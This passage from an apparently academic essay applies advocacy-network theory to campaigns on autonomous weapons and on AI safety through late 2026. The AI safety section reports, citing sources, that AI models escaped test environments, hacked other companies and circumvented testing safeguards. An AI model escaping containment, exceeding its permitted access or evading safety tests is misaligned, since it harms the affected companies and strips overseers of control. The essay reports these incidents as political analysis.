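Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, an objection that holds however accurate the machine becomes. They also recommended asking for a legal requirement of human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon, and pressing the CCW's members to decide by majority vote, because the convention's text does not require consensus.

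Later events support the advice about dignity. In a November 2026 working paper, the US government argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Rosert and Sauer had expected this reply to any argument based on the weapons' inaccuracy. Appeals to dignity avoid this reply, but they have not changed the US government's position either.

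Campaigners had begun to adopt the demand for human control in 2019, before the article appeared, and have now largely done so. Human Rights Watch now wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulation of other autonomous systems. The CCW's members have not taken up majority voting, and kept to consensus at their review conference in November 2026.

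### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after running past its deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. A group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement since 2024, and in September 2026 the members agreed on a non-binding text, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

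The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Russia objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the diplomats talked informally. Stanciuc adds that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Opposition therefore went beyond the two powers that campaigners criticised most.

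ABC News reports that states finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some states had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected states to work out in the next talks which weapons they could forbid and which they could regulate.

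Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The decision goes further than the experts' 2023 mandate, which asked them only to formulate elements of an instrument, but it also allows the objectors to spend two years working towards a voluntary instrument.

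### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners say that a small minority thwarted the majority, and they cite several counts that measure different things. The 2020 count of 30 covers CCW members that supported a ban. The campaign's 2026 count of 130 covers countries that favour a legally binding instrument, which could regulate many autonomous weapons without banning them. That count must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. The campaign says about a dozen states oppose binding rules.

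Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, the number in favour at the conference's midpoint. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also puts support at some 100 states. The highest figure, in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is for a UN General Assembly resolution, which a government can support without accepting any treaty obligation.

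Fewer states are ready to negotiate on an actual draft. By September 2026 more than 70 accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had joined a statement to that effect. Even the 70 make up more than a third of the UN's 193 members, so support has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold without producing a treaty. Their requirement that influential states be among the supporters helps to explain why.

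### Whether the missing harm has arrived

The wars of the 2020s have given campaigners more examples to cite. The Straits Times reports that armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly being deployed in these and other conflicts. But many military drones have a human pilot, and Edwards notes that software that helps an operator find targets differs from a weapon that attacks without further approval. According to a more cautious ABC News report, activists say that forces have deployed drones able to strike independently in a few cases, but widespread use has not begun.

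Proof is hard to obtain even in those cases. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode. A surgeon could recognise a mine injury without help from the army that laid the mine, but investigators would usually need the attacking army's records to show that a program chose a target. Campaigners can therefore identify few of the many drone victims as victims of autonomous targeting.

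Battlefield use can also make a ban harder to win, because an army that relies on a weapon has more to lose by giving it up. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Negotiators banned blinding lasers before armies had built forces around them, and it may soon be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons.

### Influence so far and the rival explanations

Rosert and Sauer did not apply Keck and Sikkink's five stages of influence, but the campaign has clearly reached the first by putting autonomous weapons on the agenda. It has also done well on stated positions, since most governments say that humans must keep meaningful control. Procedures have changed in part. A formal expert group replaced informal meetings in 2017, and its mandate has grown stronger, but the CCW still decides by consensus. Policy has changed much less. No treaty exists, and the main military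 powers still reject binding rules. As for behaviour, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign itself say that armies are increasingly testing and deploying autonomous weapons.

Many campaigners blame the CCW's consensus rule. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, an advocacy group, complained in Geneva of a "dysfunctional consensus process", and some groups want to move the issue to another forum, as the landmine campaign did. The rule helps to explain the weak wording of November 2026. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. But the CCW adopted the laser ban under the same rule, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

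Sceptics point to military value, which explains the difference between the two cases. Armies gave up little when they renounced lasers designed to blind people, whereas autonomy could improve much of their equipment. This explanation also fits the list of objectors, which includes several of the world's leading arms producers. It suggests that leaving the CCW would achieve less than it did for landmines. A treaty among willing states might strengthen the norm, but the states most able to build autonomous weapons would probably stay outside it. The roughly 100 states that favoured binding rules could have tried to start a separate process in November 2026, but they accepted the weaker text instead.

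## Advocacy for AI safety

Campaigners for AI safety believe that advanced AI could escape human control or help people kill on a vast scale, and they want governments to slow, regulate or ban its development. Their main targets are a few companies, most of them American, and the governments of the United States and China, which both treat leadership in AI as a national interest. A treaty among willing middle powers, like the Ottawa treaty banning landmines, would leave out nearly everyone who builds the most capable systems.

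### From private influence to public campaigning

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. It organises open letters, grades companies on safety and lobbies legislators. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research and issues public statements. ControlAI briefs legislators and pays video creators to explain the risks. PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups, wants a treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law, whereas Stop AI has blockaded OpenAI's offices.

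For years most advocates worked in private. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and the money created a pool of people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with results including President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act. President Donald Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements.

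These reversals and the growth of industry lobbying pushed advocates towards the public. In a February 2026 survey cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, leaders in the field put advocacy, policy and governance first among their priorities. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike, directing their protest at AI companies instead of governments.

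No published study appears to apply Keck and Sikkink's theory to these campaigns, so the application below is original. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) comes closest. It treats AI researchers partly as an expert network, which can persuade officials while a question is still new and technical, and partly as workers, who can bargain because companies struggle to replace them. In April 2018, for instance, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI project for the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield expected the researchers' influence to shrink as AI became more political. His account explains pressure inside companies well but is less useful for understanding voters and foreign governments.

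### Information from evaluators and insiders

Outsiders cannot measure the risks of an unreleased AI model without help from the company that built it, so information politics depends on evaluators with access and on employees who speak out. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. Campaigners had long warned about AI that helps to build its successors, and METR gave them an estimate to cite. The estimate is too recent to have changed any law. It also suggests that researchers may lose some of the bargaining power Belfield described, because a company whose AI does more of the research loses less when a researcher quits.

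In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal testing and hacked other companies. The letter carried weight because its signatories had inside knowledge of the technology, although most of them continued to build it.

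### Open letters and a resignation

Much of the campaign's symbolic politics has consisted of public statements signed by eminent people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but none paused. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute sponsored a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #65* reported 50,000 signatories.

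The letters showed officials that respected scientists took the danger seriously. The wider public was harder to persuade. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that experts' warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argued that people react badly to talk of extinction.

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people. On 8 September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction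 within a decade above 10 per cent. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what people should do. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, Coxon's frame included a wrong and the people responsible for it, but no remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a remedy the same week, a ban on superintelligence, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, though they must have drafted it before Coxon resigned.

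Earlier departures had drawn much less attention. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Since the message had hardly changed, Lichtenberg looks to the audience for an explanation. Polls show that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of respondents in one survey worried that electricity rates would rise. He adds that online attention can grow rapidly through accidents of timing, whether or not the original claim is true. Coxon probably had much of his effect because the public was already angry with the industry for other reasons.

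### Officials and voters as leverage

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The appeal combined leverage with accountability, because the attorneys general had legal powers over OpenAI that the signatories lacked and could hold it to its founding charitable purpose. OpenAI soon agreed to leave its non-profit in formal control, but it still restructured that October.

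Elections offered more leverage, and the industry organised first. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants a single federal law to override state rules on AI. Its top target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks raised his profile (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores lost narrowly in June 2026 to a candidate who had co-sponsored the same bill.

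By November, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million and groups that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Two of the pro-regulation groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Kleinman (2026) declared on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, in *Statement*, that "the pro-human movement is winning".

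The record of another network, Public First, casts doubt on that claim. It got much of its money from Anthropic and supported candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so party explains these results better than AI does. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living. In a pre-election poll reported by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, less than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Opponents of data centres did win 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

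### Holding companies to their promises

AI companies have made many promises that campaigners can cite. With the eight companies in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), 15 had made safety commitments to the US government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. In August 2025 PauseAI publicised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied breaking the promise. The campaign embarrassed the company but did not bring about the disclosure, because Google had already published the details by the time of the letter.

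The US government has since made this tactic harder to use. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government's 2026 framework for reviewing advanced models is voluntary and that officials have kept the text private. It is hard for campaigners to accuse a company of breaking the rules when they have not seen them.

### Companies on both sides

Keck and Sikkink's list of network members does not include companies, and in the Nestlé boycott the activists were clearly separate from the firm. AI campaigners are harder to separate from the industry. Anthropic is one of their targets, yet it gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the industry's political spending, takes donations from employees of AI companies. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of major AI companies asked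 the UN to regulate the technology they were building.

These ties give the network inside knowledge and money, but they make its victories harder to interpret. The independent researcher Molly White, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), thinks the rival campaign groups mirror the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a law suits one company better than another, its passage may reflect that company's lobbying more than the activists' persuasion.

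Until recently, extinction risk was also a poor match for the theory's conditions. Extinction has no past victims, and experts dispute several steps in the causal chain from a company's decision to the end of humanity. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a story in which everyone dies leaves listeners with nobody to rescue. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The incidents of summer 2026 provided a shorter chain, with a named developer, a model that broke out and a hacked company. Public attention surged two months later. The theory would predict that order, though anger about data centres was growing at the same time.

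### Outside pressure on Washington and Beijing

American campaigners can vote, sue and lobby at home, so they have little need for the boomerang pattern. The pattern applies better to people elsewhere, who would share the risks of American and Chinese AI but have no vote in either country. Some of their governments have started to act. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards.

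*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a club of Western leaders who coordinated by text message and regard the United States as reluctant to address the risks. So far these leaders have used moral leverage. They could also use material leverage, because the EU controls access to a large market and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Restricting access to either would risk retaliation from Washington, which is a strong reason to doubt that they will do it.

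The activist network has little presence in China. Prominent Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about AI, but PauseAI, which has groups in more than 15 countries, had no organised presence in Asia in mid-2026. China's government also leaves little room for independent campaigns, so foreign activists lack a local partner whose grievance they could take abroad. Instead, the two governments are talking directly. Their leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in the spring of 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, and a formal dialogue had begun by late September. The network also has little presence in the global South, where the hunger strike in India is one of its few visible actions.

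### Whether to build a mass movement

Keck and Sikkink observed that advocacy networks rarely rely on mass mobilisation, but some AI safety advocates think theirs must. PauseAI's organisers argue that politicians who privately accept the danger will not act until enough voters demand it. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written for Waging Nonviolence by a researcher at Social Change Lab, lists what successful movements have needed: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It found most of these missing for AI in 2025.

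Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, replied that advocates could start a movement but not control it. Movements hold together around a fixed demand, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If activists had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, their demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can see deaths fall and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen. Leicht therefore expected members to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies.

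He also feared that advocates would lose the support they already had. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which he attributed to opposition that looked spontaneous. If donors had organised that opposition, he argued, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. He also thought that protesters who went too far would discredit the experts. He preferred narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

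Events since then support parts of his case. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist, though Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The largest public protests of 2026 concerned data centres, and Guardrails Alliance says the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. But safety groups did not create most of this anger and could not have prevented it by avoiding public protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for working with it, because worries about jobs and surveillance may lead people to take loss of control seriously. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that involving the public is not very dangerous and that too little regulation would be far worse than too much.

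Advocates also disagree about what worried employees should do. The writer Scott Alexander opposes a strategy of simply quitting and raising the alarm, and wants to leave room for the more careful companies to race ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to the same race that nationalists want, in gentler language. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical gap is smaller than it looks. Belfield thought researchers' influence depended on their cohesion, and this disagreement began just as politicians had started to listen.

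### Influence by late 2026

The campaign has reached the first of Keck and Sikkink's stages, since presidents, senators and the UN now discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but advocates cannot take most of the credit. The Center for AI Safety, itself an advocate, says the issue gained attention in Washington in the spring of 2026 because of the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Similar warnings had achieved less in 2023 and 2024. Advocates contributed an explanation and a set of proposals that were ready when the models and incidents made people look for them.

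Stated positions have changed too, as the 21-country call shows, although company leaders had already acknowledged the risk of extinction in 2023. Procedures have changed unevenly. Insider advocacy contributed a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, whereas the private US framework gives campaigners little to use. Six companies also signed a White House accord in October 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

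The clearest evidence that the advocates themselves influenced policy comes from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode describes its own Nathan Calvin, who had earlier worked for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as a central figure behind the law. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, so the advocates succeeded by asking for less. The incidents and the surge of public attention in 2026 cannot explain the law, because they came after it.

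Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, has not become law, and neither have the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, which would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that the Democratic victory makes strong legislation much more likely, but also that AI decided few votes outside local contests. If a federal law does pass, advocates will have done more to shape its contents than to create the majority behind it.

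Behaviour has changed least. Companies now publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models, but none has stopped building more capable ones. If METR's estimate is right, at least one leading developer is progressing twice as fast as it was a year ago.
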